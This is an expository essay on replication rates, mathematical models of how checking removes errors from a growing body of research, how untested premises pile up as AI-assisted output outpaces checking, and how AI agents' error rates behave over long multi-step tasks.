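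Two large replication efforts in machine learning examined papers from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). According to a Chinese report, 虎嗅网's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a group called SAI reviewed all 168 papers chosen for talks from 23,918 submissions and completed 105 reproductions. The AI company Hugging Face ran a public challenge in which 1,221 people used coding agents to test papers (Abid, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*).

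| Project | Sample | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCORE, new data | 164 papers | Significant result in the original pattern | 49% |
| SCORE, same data and analysis | 143 papers | Approximately the same result | 74% |
| SCORE, same data, other analyses | 100 papers | Same conclusion | 74% of analyses |
| Sports science, new data | 25 studies | Significance and a compatible effect size | 28% |
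| Psychology, raw data | 64 articles | Full reproduction | 28% |
| SAI, ICML papers | 105 papers | More than 80% of claims reproduced | 8% |
| Hugging Face, ICML papers | 2,226 papers | Paper fully reproduced | 12% |

SAI's failures included missing files, code that would not run and models that were no longer online, as well as results that did not match, so the machine-learning rates do not mean that about 90% of the papers are wrong. In the Hugging Face challenge, an automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Participants chose the papers, so the sample was not random.

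Missing materials are a common obstacle. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI system to inspect 100 papers from another leading machine-learning conference. The system found code for 87 papers, but it found the code behind every result it traced for only 8. The psychology teams fully reproduced 58% of articles when they started from the authors' final dataset, twice the rate when they started from raw data.

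The definition of success can greatly change a reproduction rate. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026), an AI model reran the code behind 4,452 economics articles and flagged discrepancies in 78% of them. This does not contradict SCORE's finding that 74% of papers reproduced at least approximately, because the 78% includes articles with a discrepancy anywhere in the text or appendix.

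SCORE's success rate for the same replications ranged from 29% to 75%, depending on which of 13 criteria was used. van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, found that one original study and one replication of typical size often contain too little information for a firm conclusion. Villaseñor and Nax (2026), in *A meta-perspective on reproducibility and replication rates*, compared 31 replication projects and found large differences between criteria but no overall improvement over time.

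### What the rates mean for a premise

A premise picked at random from the papers in SCORE's replication sample would have about a 49% chance of replicating, and three independent premises would have a 12% chance of all replicating. Putting these numbers straight into a series model would be a mistake, though.

One reason is that a true finding can fail to replicate. In the example with 1,000 hypotheses, 64% of positive findings are true, but only 53% replicate because the replications miss some real effects. We can run the same calculation backwards to estimate how many of SCORE's findings were true from its 49% success rate. If the replications detected every real effect, and 2.5% of false findings replicated by luck, 48% of the findings would be true. If the replications detected only 70% of real effects, 69% would be true.

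Power is uncertain because the real effects appear smaller than the published ones. The replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect effects of the original size, but the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Van Aert and colleagues combined each original with its replication and rejected the hypothesis of no effect in 59% to 81% of pairs, depending on the method. This suggests that many of the failed replications tested effects that were real but smaller than published.

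We also cannot infer from the replication rates whether false findings come from unlikely hypotheses or from bias. With a 10% prior and no bias, 64% of positive findings are true, compared with 59% for a 20% prior and 10% bias. These two situations would look almost the same in a replication project, but they call for different remedies.

Researchers also choose premises selectively. In SCORE, people predicted with 76–78% accuracy whether findings would replicate. If a researcher correctly classified 77% of the findings that replicate and 77% of those that don't, and built only on those they expected to replicate, about 76% of their premises would replicate, compared with 49% if they chose at random. The three automated systems that SCORE tested did not predict replication consistently well, so researchers who relied on them might not get the same benefit.

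The rates also come from particular fields and years. SCORE sampled only positive results from before 2019, and many journals have since tightened their rules on sharing data. Moonesinghe and colleagues cite a survey of early genetics research in which only 6 of 166 frequently studied links between genes and diseases replicated consistently. None of these rates applies to mathematical proofs, where errors arise in other ways.

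A later study may depend on the size of an effect as well as its existence. Suppose a researcher reads about a correlation of 0.25 and plans a study with 80% power to detect it, which requires about 123 participants. If the true correlation is 0.10, the power is only about 20%, and the study will probably fail to detect the effect even though it exists in the reported direction. That failure multiplies the odds that the effect exists by 0.84, so the researcher learns very little about whether it does.

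## How much checking keeps a growing body of results sound

Replication projects show how a literature stands at one moment. Researchers meanwhile keep building on its findings, and now and then someone discovers that an old one is wrong. In 2023 Omri Ben-Eliezer, Dan Mikulincer, Elchanan Mossel and Madhu Sudan published a model of this process, the cumulative knowledge process. A dependency graph grows by one result at a time under four rules:

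1. The new result takes one accepted result as its premise. The chance of picking a given result is proportional to one plus the number of accepted results that already use it directly, so popular results attract more work.
2. With probability ε, the new derivation is faulty.
3. With probability p, the new result triggers a check. The checker examines the new derivation, then its premise's derivation, and so on up to k links back.
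4. The checker stops at the first result that is faulty or already discredited, and discredits everything on the path from there to the new result. Nobody builds on a discredited result again.

A result is unsupported if its own derivation or any derivation it depends on is faulty. Ordinary refereeing, in which the referee accepts the premises without checking them, corresponds to k = 0.

### Seven results by hand

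Suppose that k = 2 and that the process starts from one sound result, numbered 0. Only result 1 has a faulty derivation.

| New result | Premise | Check | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (faulty) | 0 | No | Everyone accepts it |
| 2 | 1 | No | Everyone accepts it |
| 3 | 2 | No | Everyone accepts it |
| 4 | 1 | No | Everyone accepts it |
| 5 | 3 | Yes | The checker reads 5, 3 and 2 and finds nothing |
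| 6 | 2 | Yes | The checker reads 6, 2 and 1, and discredits all three |
| 7 | 3 | Yes | The checker sees that 2 is discredited, and discredits 3 and 7 |

```
0 → 1 → 2 → 3 → 5
    |   |   └─→ 7
    |   └─→ 6
    └─→ 4
```

Results 0, 4 and 5 are still accepted, although 4 and 5 both rest on the fault in 1. No accepted result uses any of the three, so each is equally likely to be the next premise. The next result will therefore rest on unsupported work with probability 2/3, even though a checker has already found the original error. If the check at step 5 had gone one link further, it would have discredited 1, 2, 3 and 5, leaving 4 as the only unsupported result still accepted.

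The side branches survive because of rule 4. Brandenberger, Marcussen and colleagues (2024) defend the rule as realistic in *Errors are Robustly Tamed in Cumulative Knowledge Processes*. Someone who finds an error may tell whoever wrote the flawed paper and the few other papers they checked, but will rarely have the time or means to contact everyone whose work depends on the flawed result.

### When errors die out

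The main theorems concern a simple version in which the first result is faulty and every later derivation is sound. Every result is then unsupported, and the question is whether checkers eventually discredit them all. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues prove the following:

- If p is at least 6/7 and k is at least 5, the whole structure is eventually discredited, with probability 1.
- If p is at most 1/4, some unsupported results may stay accepted forever, however far back the checks go.
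- If k = 2, the same can happen at any checking rate below 100%.

"May" means with some positive probability. If the very first new result triggers a check, for example, the error is gone at once.

The theorems don't cover the cases where p is between 1/4 and 6/7 and k is above 2, or where p is higher but k is 3 or 4. Brandenberger and colleagues proved that, when each result has one premise, errors that are eliminated at one p and k are also eliminated if either is raised. Each depth therefore has a single critical checking rate, but nobody has calculated it.

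Checking surprisingly fails at k = 2 even when nearly every result triggers a check. Suppose a discredited result has one accepted dependent, R, and R has only one accepted dependent of its own. A checker who looks two links back can discredit R only when a new result attaches directly to R. Once the branch below R contains n results, the chance that the next one attaches directly to R is about 1/n. The expected size of the branch before this happens is infinite, and by then the branch contains many other results like R.

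### Why the threshold is 6/7

The proof of elimination uses a score that measures how much unsupported work is still accepted and how hard it is to reach. Accepted results form fragments, and each fragment has at its top a result that is faulty or has a discredited premise. A result that is d links from the top of its fragment and is used by k accepted results scores 2^d(1 + k). S is the fragment's total score, and D is the sum of 1 + k over its results.

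A new result that nobody checks raises the score by at most 3S/D on average. A successful check removes the top of the fragment and brings everything left at least one link closer to a top, so the score falls by at least half. In a large fragment, the new result lands close enough to the top for a check to succeed with probability at least (2k − 3)/D. The average change in the score is therefore at most

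(S/D) × (3 − (2k − 3)p/2).

With k = 5, the second factor is 3 − 3.5p, which reaches zero at p = 6/7. Small fragments give the same threshold. A score that cannot be negative, tends to fall, and always moves by at least 1 must eventually reach zero, and at that point no accepted results are left.

The true threshold may be well below 6/7, because the bound assumes the worst arrangement of results. For example, in a fragment that is a chain of three results below a discredited one, with a score of 10, an unchecked result adds 6 on average and a checked one removes 8. The score therefore tends to fall when p exceeds 3/7, or about 43%.

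Ben-Eliezer and colleagues prove survival by counting fragments and leaves, where a leaf is an accepted result that no other accepted result uses. A new result attaches to a leaf less than half the time, and otherwise it adds a leaf. After subtracting what checkers remove, the count grows by more than ½ − 2p per step on average, which is positive when p is below 1/4.

### Deep checks cannot replace frequent ones

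Even a checker who traces a result back to the foundations discredits only the results on that one path. If only a quarter of results trigger a check, new side branches can appear faster than checkers discredit them.

Deep checks limit the size of any one fragment. If p is at least 12/(2k − 3), after t results no fragment is likely to be much larger than t^0.55, which is a shrinking share of the total. Meeting this condition requires checking 26 links back when p is 25%, and 62 when p is 10%.

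When k = 26, this guarantee is useful only above around ten trillion results, because the detailed bound multiplies t^0.55 by a constant of about 700,000. Without that constant, the bound for a million results would be about 2,000, or 0.2% of the total. The guarantee also limits each fragment separately, and in the simple model every accepted result is unsupported whether the results form one large fragment or a thousand small ones.

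Rare, deep checks don't save effort. Checking a quarter of results 26 links back requires reading up to 6.8 derivations per new result on average. Checking six out of every seven results only 5 links back requires reading up to 5.1 and eliminates the error.

A better remedy for rare checking is to change rule 4 so that a single check that finds a fault discredits the faulty result and everything that depends on it. With p = 10% and checks that reach the foundations, an error in the simple model would then last for only about ten results on average. This change requires a record of which results use which. OpenAI had one in October, at least for its own papers, and withdrew B and C together with A. A Lean library rejects dependent results automatically, because a proof that uses a broken lemma no longer passes the computer's check.

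### New errors, several premises and bad actors

In the full model, new errors keep arriving, so some recent ones are always undetected. Elimination now means that, for any given error, checkers eventually discredit every result that depends on it. Brandenberger and colleagues extend the model to results with several premises and give general conditions for elimination and survival. The table applies these conditions to the original rule for choosing premises. The survival column assumes one premise per result, and the elimination column assumes checks that go back at least 5 links.

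| Per-step error rate ε | Errors can survive if p is below | Errors die out if p is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| 5% | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.91 |

The last survival figure comes from the rule that errors can survive whenever p is less than ε. This rule follows from counting the faulty results in a branch, plus the results with a discredited premise. Each new result adds one to this count if it is faulty and nobody checks it, which has probability ε(1 − p). It removes at most one if it is sound and triggers a check, which has probability p(1 − ε). The difference is ε − p, so the count tends to grow when errors are more common than checks, regardless of how deep the checks go. If each premise can trigger its own check, p in this rule becomes p times the average number of premises.

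When the conditions for elimination hold, accepted work is mostly sound. The expected number of accepted but unsupported results is at most

ε(1 − p)/(1 − ε)

times the expected number of supported ones. With ε = 5% and p = 90%, that is about one in 190. If nobody checked anything, about 31% of the first million results would be unsupported at the same error rate. Even that figure is low for such a large literature, because with one premise each, a typical result has only about seven links beneath it.

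More premises per result give a checker more routes to an old error. In the simple model, two premises per result lower the proven threshold from 0.86 to 0.79 and the required depth from 5 links to 4. With five premises, 0.71 is enough at the same depth. The lower threshold doesn't reduce the work of checking, because p is now the chance of a check for each premise, and each check follows many paths. With five premises, examining three levels can mean reading 155 papers. When new errors keep arriving, the proven threshold is no lower than with one premise.

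The model also allows for an adversary who, with probability q, adds the next result, decides whether it is faulty, and chooses up to r premises for it. With ε = 5%, p = 95% and k = 5, the proof still guarantees elimination for q up to about 9% if each adversarial result has one premise, or up to about 6% if each can have three.

The amount of checking needed also depends on how researchers choose premises. If they choose uniformly among accepted results and new errors are rare, checking about 80% of results 6 links back is enough. But if a result's chance of being chosen grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of results that use it, errors can always survive. A field in which nearly everyone builds on a few famous results could therefore be harder to keep sound.

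Brandenberger and colleagues also ran simulations, starting from a faulty result followed by a chain of 24 sound derivations. For each combination of settings, they ran 20 simulations that each added 2,000 results, with ε either 0 or 25%. As p rose, errors went from surviving to dying out, and they died out over a wider range of settings when each result had more premises. The simulations support the conjecture of a sharp threshold, but they varied p only in steps of 0.1, and an error that lasts for 2,000 results might still disappear later.

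### Errors that checkers cannot see

The basic model assumes that a checker who reads a faulty derivation always notices the fault. Brandenberger and colleagues instead let the checker notice each fault independently with probability pₑ. The model's results then hold with p × pₑ in place of p. If 95% of results trigger a check and checkers notice 90% of faults, the effective rate is 0.855, just short of the 0.861 needed when ε is 5%.

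Independence between errors matters less, because the proof requires only a limit on the chance that the next result is faulty, whatever has happened so far. If that chance never exceeds 50%, then p = 0.91 and k = 5 are enough even when errors come in clusters. A cluster may leave much of the literature unsupported for a while, but checkers will eventually clear it.

Repeated checking relies on each check missing faults independently of the others. Suppose that 10% of faults come from a misconception that authors and checkers share. No number of checks will find these faults, so p is effectively zero for them. Even if checkers catch every other fault immediately, with ε = 5% about one new result in 200 will contain a fault they cannot detect.

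To see how this builds up, start with a sound literature and let each new result choose its premises uniformly. If δ is the rate of invisible faults and the literature grows to T times its original size, the share of results that have support is about T^(−δ) with one premise per result. With two independently chosen premises, it is about

1 / (1 − δ + δT).

| Growth of the literature | Unsupported, one premise each | Unsupported, two premises each |
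|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.1% | 4.3% |
| 100 times | 2.3% | 33% |
| 1,000 times | 3.4% | 83% |

Extra premises help checkers find visible errors, but they also expose each result to more invisible ones. The same figures apply if referees check every new paper and catch 90% of its faults but never look back at its premises. Checking older work would help in that case. If the checkers share a blind spot, more checks of the same kind achieve nothing, and finding the errors takes a result test or a checker without the misconception.

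The model also assumes that checkers never condemn a sound result. If a checker has a 1% chance of wrongly condemning each sound derivation, a check that reads six of them will condemn at least one about 6% of the time. A check that goes 26 links back reads 27 derivations, which raises the figure to 24%. Later checkers spread the damage because they treat everything built on a discredited premise as unsupported. When p and k are high enough to eliminate errors, the same process eventually discredits everything that depends on a wrongly condemned result. A real system of checks therefore needs a way to appeal and reinstate results, which the model lacks.

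### Errors in the proofs about errors

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues thank several readers for finding mistakes in the paper's proofs. They previously claimed that checking 4 links back was enough to eliminate errors, but now say 5. The old proof treated the top of a fragment as visibly false, but the checker has to go one link further, to its discredited premise. The same correction raised the depth needed to limit fragments at p = 1/4 from 25 links to 26. One of those readers, Anna Brandenberger, is the first author of the paper that extended the model, so here someone who built on a result also checked it.

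The current version still has a small error. For very deep checks, it simplifies the condition for elimination to p > (6 − 4ε)/(7 − 5ε), but its own inequality gives p > (6 − 2ε)/(7 − 3ε). At ε = 50%, the correction raises the threshold from 0.89 to 0.91. The theorem still holds because it requires only that some rate below 100% be enough.

### Reliable circuits from unreliable parts

Computer designers faced a related problem much earlier. John von Neumann (1956), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked how a circuit can compute reliably if all its components sometimes fail, including the ones that correct errors. Suppose that three independent copies of a signal are each wrong with probability η, and that a component with failure rate ε outputs the majority value. The output is wrong with probability

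ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If designers repeat this stage many times, always with independent copies, the error rate settles at about 1.03% when ε is 1% and 14.6% when ε is 10%. When ε is 1/6 or more, the error rate drifts towards 50%, where the signal carries no information. In 1991 Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller proved that no circuit of three-input components can tolerate a failure rate of 1/6 or more if it uses each component's output only once.

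Unlike the circuit's threshold, which limits how often its parts can fail, the threshold in a cumulative knowledge process is a minimum amount of checking. With perfect checkers, even a 50% error rate is tolerable if 91% of results trigger a check. The majority components that do the circuit's checking fail as often as its other parts. If research checkers can also miss faults, the quality of checking has a threshold too. When new errors are rare, checkers must notice at least 86% of faults to meet the proven condition, even if every result triggers a check.

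Circuit designers can choose how to connect the parts, but people checking a scientific literature have to work with the dependencies its authors created. Their advantage is that a correct proof stays correct without maintenance, whereas information stored in an unreliable computer decays unless it is actively maintained (Gács, 1986). Checkers can therefore concentrate on finding existing errors.

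## How fast unverified premises pile up when output outpaces checking

A cumulative knowledge process eliminates errors if a large enough share of new results triggers a check. If researchers use AI to produce twice as many results and the number of checks stays the same, that share halves. More and more untested results then depend on other untested results.

### A simple model of untested premises

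This model is illustrative, and its numbers do not describe any real field. Each result uses m premises, and a share u of results has never had a result test. To find the untested premises a new result depends on, someone traces its premises back and stops at each tested result, because a result test supports a result regardless of the premises behind it.

On average, mu of a new result's premises are untested. Each of these has mu untested premises of its own, which makes (mu)² at the second level, (mu)³ at the third, and so on. The expected number of untested results beneath the new one is therefore

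mu + (mu)² + (mu)³ + … = mu / (1 − mu).

The sum is finite only if mu is below 1. By the same arithmetic, an epidemic dies out if each case infects fewer than one other person on average. To keep mu below 1, the tested share must be above 1 − 1/m, which is 50% with two premises per result, 80% with five and 90% with ten.

Suppose that a field tests 100 of its new results each year and that each result uses two premises. The last column of the table assumes a per-step error rate of 2%.

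| Results a year | Untested share u | mu | Untested results beneath a new one | Probability of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 97% |
| 150 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2 | 94% |
| 180 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 8 | 87% |
| 200 | 0.50 | 1.00 | no limit | 75% |
| 250 | 0.60 | 1.20 | no limit | 41% |

At 125 results a year, each new result rests on an average of about 0.67 untested ones. Raising output by a fifth, from 150 to 180 a year, quadruples the average. At 200 or more a year, the average keeps growing as the literature grows.

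The probability of support, R, solves the equation

R = (1 − ε)(1 − u + uR)^m.

The new step has to be sound, and each premise has to be either tested or untested but supported. The equation assumes that tested results are true, that the literature is very large, and that no two lines of premises share a result.

At 250 results a year, more careful work hardly helps. Cutting the error rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise R only from 41% to 44%, because the trace never ends for 56% of new results, and an endless set of steps is bound to include an error.

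A real literature is finite, so the decline takes time. If researchers choose premises uniformly among all earlier results, a new result depends on about 10 untested ones when the literature contains 1,000 results, and about 40 when it contains a million. In the long run, this number grows only as the sixth root of the size of the literature. At 1,000 results, a new one would still have support a little over 80% of the time.

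Even below the threshold, the table overstates the probability of support if tests can be wrong. At 125 results a year, the trace ends at an average of 2.7 tested results. If each has a 3% chance of being false, as after the successful replication in the earlier example, the probability of support drops from 97% to about 89%.

Testers can also do better than the table by choosing what to test, because u is the untested share of premises, and some results serve as premises far more often than others. Suppose that at 250 results a year, the 100 tested results supply 70% of all premises. Then u is 0.3, mu is 0.6, and a new result depends, directly or indirectly, on only 1.5 untested results on average. It is difficult, however, to know early enough which results other people will use.

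### Depth grows slowly and ancestors grow fast

If nobody tests anything, tracing a result's premises leads back to the first result. A result's ancestors are all the results it depends on, directly or indirectly. Mathematicians have studied a random dependency graph in which each new result has a fixed number of premises, chosen uniformly at random from all earlier results.

Chains of dependent results lengthen slowly as results accumulate. In *Long and short paths in uniform random recursive dags*, Devroye and Janson (2009) analysed chains from a new result back to the first one. With two premises per result, the shortest chain has about 0.37 ln n links after n results, where ln is the natural logarithm. They expected the longest to have about 4.31 ln n links, and *Longest path distance in random circuits* (2011) proved a general theorem about the longest chain.

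The number of ancestors grows much faster. Janson (2023), in *The number of descendants in a random directed acyclic graph*, proved that the average is about 2.09√n with two premises per result. (Janson calls them descendants because the paper's arrows point the other way.) With d premises per result, the number grows as n^((d − 1)/d), which is n^0.8 for five premises.

| Results so far | Longest chain, two premises | Ancestors, two premises | Ancestors, five premises |
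|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40 | 209 | 2,200 |
| 1 million | 60 | 2,090 | 87,000 |
| 100 million | 79 | 20,900 | 3.5 million |

The square root arises because lines of premises merge. Someone tracing back from result n follows two lines at first, and each line splits in two whenever it reaches another result. By result √n, they are following up to about 2√n lines, but there are only √n earlier results, so many lines must lead to the same results, and the number of new ancestors stops growing.

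In the series model, a conclusion's risk depends on the number of distinct steps beneath it (its ancestors), so that number matters more than the length of the longest chain. Take a literature of 10,000 results with a 2% error rate and two premises per result. A new result rests on an average of 209 steps, about four of them faulty, and has about a 4% chance of being supported. Counting only the longest chain, which has 40 links, would put that chance at 44%. Growing the literature to a million results lengthens the longest chain by only half but multiplies the number of ancestors by ten.

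Different results also share many of their ancestors. Burghart (2026), in *Ancestries in random d-DAGs*, proved that when each result has two premises, two consecutive results share on average 13/24, or 54%, of each one's ancestors. The earliest results are ancestors of almost all the others. By Burghart's formula, in a literature of a million results, result number 100 is typically an ancestor of about 99% of the others, result number 1,000 of 41%, and result number 10,000 of less than 1%.

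A fault in one of the first 100 results would undermine nearly the whole literature, and the failures would seem to have a common cause to anyone who did not trace which results depend on which. Testing an early result does far more good than testing a recent one, unless other work has already tested the early result indirectly.

Uniform choice is unrealistic because researchers mostly build on recent work. If every premise came from the latest 10% of the literature, a chain that followed one randomly chosen premise at each step would be about 19 times as long as under uniform choice. The theorem in *Longest path distance in random circuits* also covers this case, and the longest chain still grows only as the logarithm of the number of results.

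### Dependencies in a library of proofs

Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, is a rare case where the complete dependency graph is available, because Lean records every premise a proof uses. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, analysed a version from February 2026. It contained 308,129 declarations, mostly theorems and definitions, and 8.4 million links between them. A declaration used 27.4 premises on average, with a median of 19, and the graph was 84 layers deep.

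With 27 premises per declaration, the tested share in the branching model would have to exceed 96%. That figure overstates how much human readers would have to check, because Lean automatically adds 74% of the links, for routine facts that a mathematician would not mention. Without those links, each declaration has about seven premises, and the threshold is 86%.

A random graph with as many premises per result as Mathlib would have several hundred layers, but Mathlib has far fewer. One reason is that its declarations often use basic concepts directly. For example, 26,637 of them use the definition of the real numbers, while 45% of the theorems are not used by any other declaration. Testers in a field like this could protect a great deal of work by concentrating on a small number of results.

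*TheoremGraph* (2026) covers 25 Lean libraries with 388,105 declarations. Mathlib contains 90.5% of these declarations, and most of the other libraries' dependencies lead into it. A badly stated definition in Mathlib could therefore affect many projects that otherwise have little in common.

Short proofs can also depend on many premises. *Eliciting implicit assumptions of proofs in the MIZAR Mathematical Library* (2011) examined a library for Mizar, an older proof checker. One theorem in the library is a step toward the Jordan curve theorem, which says that a closed curve that never crosses itself divides the plane in two. Its proof has only three steps but depends indirectly on 113 basic properties, such as commutativity, that Mizar can apply without the author mentioning them.

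Counting every route to an ancestor, instead of counting each ancestor once, can give a total far larger than the number of ancestors. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) took an October 2025 version of Mathlib and replaced every reference with its full contents, down to the most basic terms. The length roughly doubled with each layer, and the longest item reached about 10¹⁰⁴ terms, although the library had fewer than half a million elements and so no item could have more distinct ancestors than that. Their graph was also about 300 layers deep, compared with 84 for Li and colleagues, who built theirs differently and included fewer elements, so depth depends on what counts as a result even in a fully recorded library.

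Mathlib can support this many dependencies because a small program at the core of Lean checks every proof. The untested share of its proofs therefore stays effectively zero as layers accumulate, though a definition or theorem statement can still be wrong.

### Papers are outpacing moderators

Most research has no such program, and its output is rising quickly. arXiv is the largest server for preprints, which are papers that authors post without waiting for peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives arXiv's monthly submissions.

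| Month | Submissions | Average growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 10% a year |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 40% a year |

The September 2026 papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or about one for every 4.5 papers. Submissions to the main artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years, according to 闻乐 (2026), while submissions to other categories roughly doubled overall. Boboris says AI tools are contributing to the increase, but the submission counts do not show how much of it the tools caused.

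On 1 October arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, including any that moderators reject. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, and the physicist who blogs as telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions rose another 4% in October, to a record 42,152. One month is too short to judge the policy, since submissions might have risen faster without it.

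These figures measure output and the strain on moderators, but they provide little information about the share of results that have been tested. Moderators decide whether a paper is suitable for the server. They don't replicate its findings or check every step. If moderators are struggling to keep up with even this quick screening, testing is unlikely to have kept pace with output unless it now takes much less time and effort, since a replication can take months.

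Suppose that a field tested 60% of its results in 2024 and that each result used two premises. Each new result would then rest, directly or indirectly, on an average of four untested ones. If output grew as fast as arXiv's submissions and the number of tests stayed the same, the tested share would fall to 31% by 2026. That is well below the 50% threshold, so the number of untested results beneath each new one would grow with the literature. A field that tested only 30% in 2024 would already have been below the threshold.

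Submission counts probably overstate the growth in results. arXiv complains of "salami" papers, in which authors divide one study into several papers. Three papers that report parts of one experiment count as three submissions, but one replication may test all three. Someone applying the model to real data should therefore count findings that need separate tests.

A limit on submissions can raise the tested share by reducing output, but it also holds back good work. Avasthi (2026) objects that how much science enters the record now depends on volunteers' time, when it should depend on how much science is being done. A limit also doesn't stop people from using results they publish elsewhere. Adding tests avoids both problems if enough good tests are available.

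### Does AI make checking cheap enough?

One objection is that AI also makes checking easier. In the model, a field that produces ten times as many results and runs ten times as many tests has the same u as before, so it does no worse. At 250 results a year with two premises each, the field needs more than 125 tests a year to stay below the threshold, and AI could plausibly supply them.

There is some evidence that checking can speed up too. In Hugging Face's public challenge, people with coding agents examined more than ten times as many papers as the SCORE programme replicated with new data. But rerunning a paper's code checks only the steps from data to result, so any fault in the original data remains. The case is stronger in mathematics, because a computer can check a complete Lean proof with little effort, though fewer than half of the papers in OpenAI's October release came with Lean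 code.

Whether checking keeps up depends on the share of results tested, counting only tests whose errors are independent of the authors' errors. Suppose that AI systems run 225 tests on the 250 results. The tested share is then 90%, and each new result rests on an average of 0.25 untested results. If half of the tests come from copies of the model that produced the results, and these copies miss the same faults as the authors, only the other half should count. That lowers the tested share to 45%, which makes mu 1.1 and puts the field past the threshold.

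Discounting those tests completely is too harsh if they catch some faults, so it is better to calculate u separately for each kind of fault. Suppose tests catch all ordinary faults, but 0.2% of steps contain one of the invisible faults described earlier, which authors and tests both miss. Then u is 0 for ordinary faults and 1 for invisible ones. For invisible faults, the trace therefore goes back to the first result.

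In the random graph with two premises per result, a new result would then have an average of 0.4 undetected faults beneath it after 10,000 results and about 4 after a million. Tests with different weaknesses could find many of these faults, especially if applied first to the oldest and most widely used results.

Whether a check is independent depends on how it works as well as who runs it. A laboratory experiment can reveal a false prediction even if the same AI model made the prediction and planned the experiment, as long as the design and analysis don't repeat the model's mistake. The proof checker Lean can reject a model's faulty proof, but it can't detect that the model misunderstood the theorem if the model made the same mistake when translating the theorem into Lean.

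## Error rates of AI agents over long chains of steps

So far, one step has meant all the new work behind a result. When an AI agent does that work, the step may contain a hundred smaller ones. An agent is a language model in a program that lets it act repeatedly, for example by searching for papers, writing code or running experiments, and it sees the outcome of each action before choosing the next. How errors build up over the smaller steps therefore affects the error rate of the whole step.

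### The longest chain an agent can complete

By the product rule, an agent that gets each step right with probability p completes t steps without error with probability pᵗ. Setting this equal to a required success rate s and solving for t gives the longest chain the agent can complete at that rate:

t = ln s / ln p.

| Step accuracy | Steps with a 50% chance of success | Steps with a 99% chance of success |
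|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests understate progress. A rise in step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks small on a short test, but it makes the longest chain an agent can complete at a given success rate about ten times as long. The formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant and that a single error makes the whole task fail.

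The same researchers then tested whether accuracy stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with whole numbers. Each turn named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, the chance of an error-free run would not fall to 50% until about turn 69.

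Accuracy fell over successive turns. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier answers that the models could see. Even when that record was entirely correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Adding wrong answers to the record reduced accuracy further, an effect they call self-conditioning.

Self-conditioning begins only after an error, so it doesn't affect the outcome of a task that a single error ruins. It does more harm when an agent could repair an early error, because one mistake leads to others that also need repair.

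Models that write out their reasoning before answering largely avoided self-conditioning, the tendency to make more errors after seeing their own earlier ones, and completed much longer chains. In tests that required many steps in one reply, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without written reasoning, while its reasoning version, R1, completed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100. Newer models have since replaced all three.

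### Does the failure rate change during a task?

Most real tasks don't divide into equal steps, so the research organization METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. Its main measure of an agent is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, measured in human working time. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close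 enough given the noise in the data.

Gus Hamilton then fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull, in which the probability of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ).

Here λ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that hazards probably decline.

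The choice of curve matters most when a task requires high reliability. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours has a 99% horizon of about 9 minutes if the hazard is constant, but only about 31 seconds under a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. Ord warns that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long, so the length of task that agents can complete with 99% reliability is not well known.

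### How a mix of tasks imitates a declining hazard

Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves comparing short tasks with long ones cannot show whether the hazard declines within a task, because tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks of each length are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The curve would show a declining hazard even though the hazard stays constant during every task.

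| Task length | Success, easy tasks | Success, hard tasks | Success, all tasks | Apparent failure rate per extra hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 50% | 72% | 28% |
| 2 hours | 87% | 25% | 56% | 22% |
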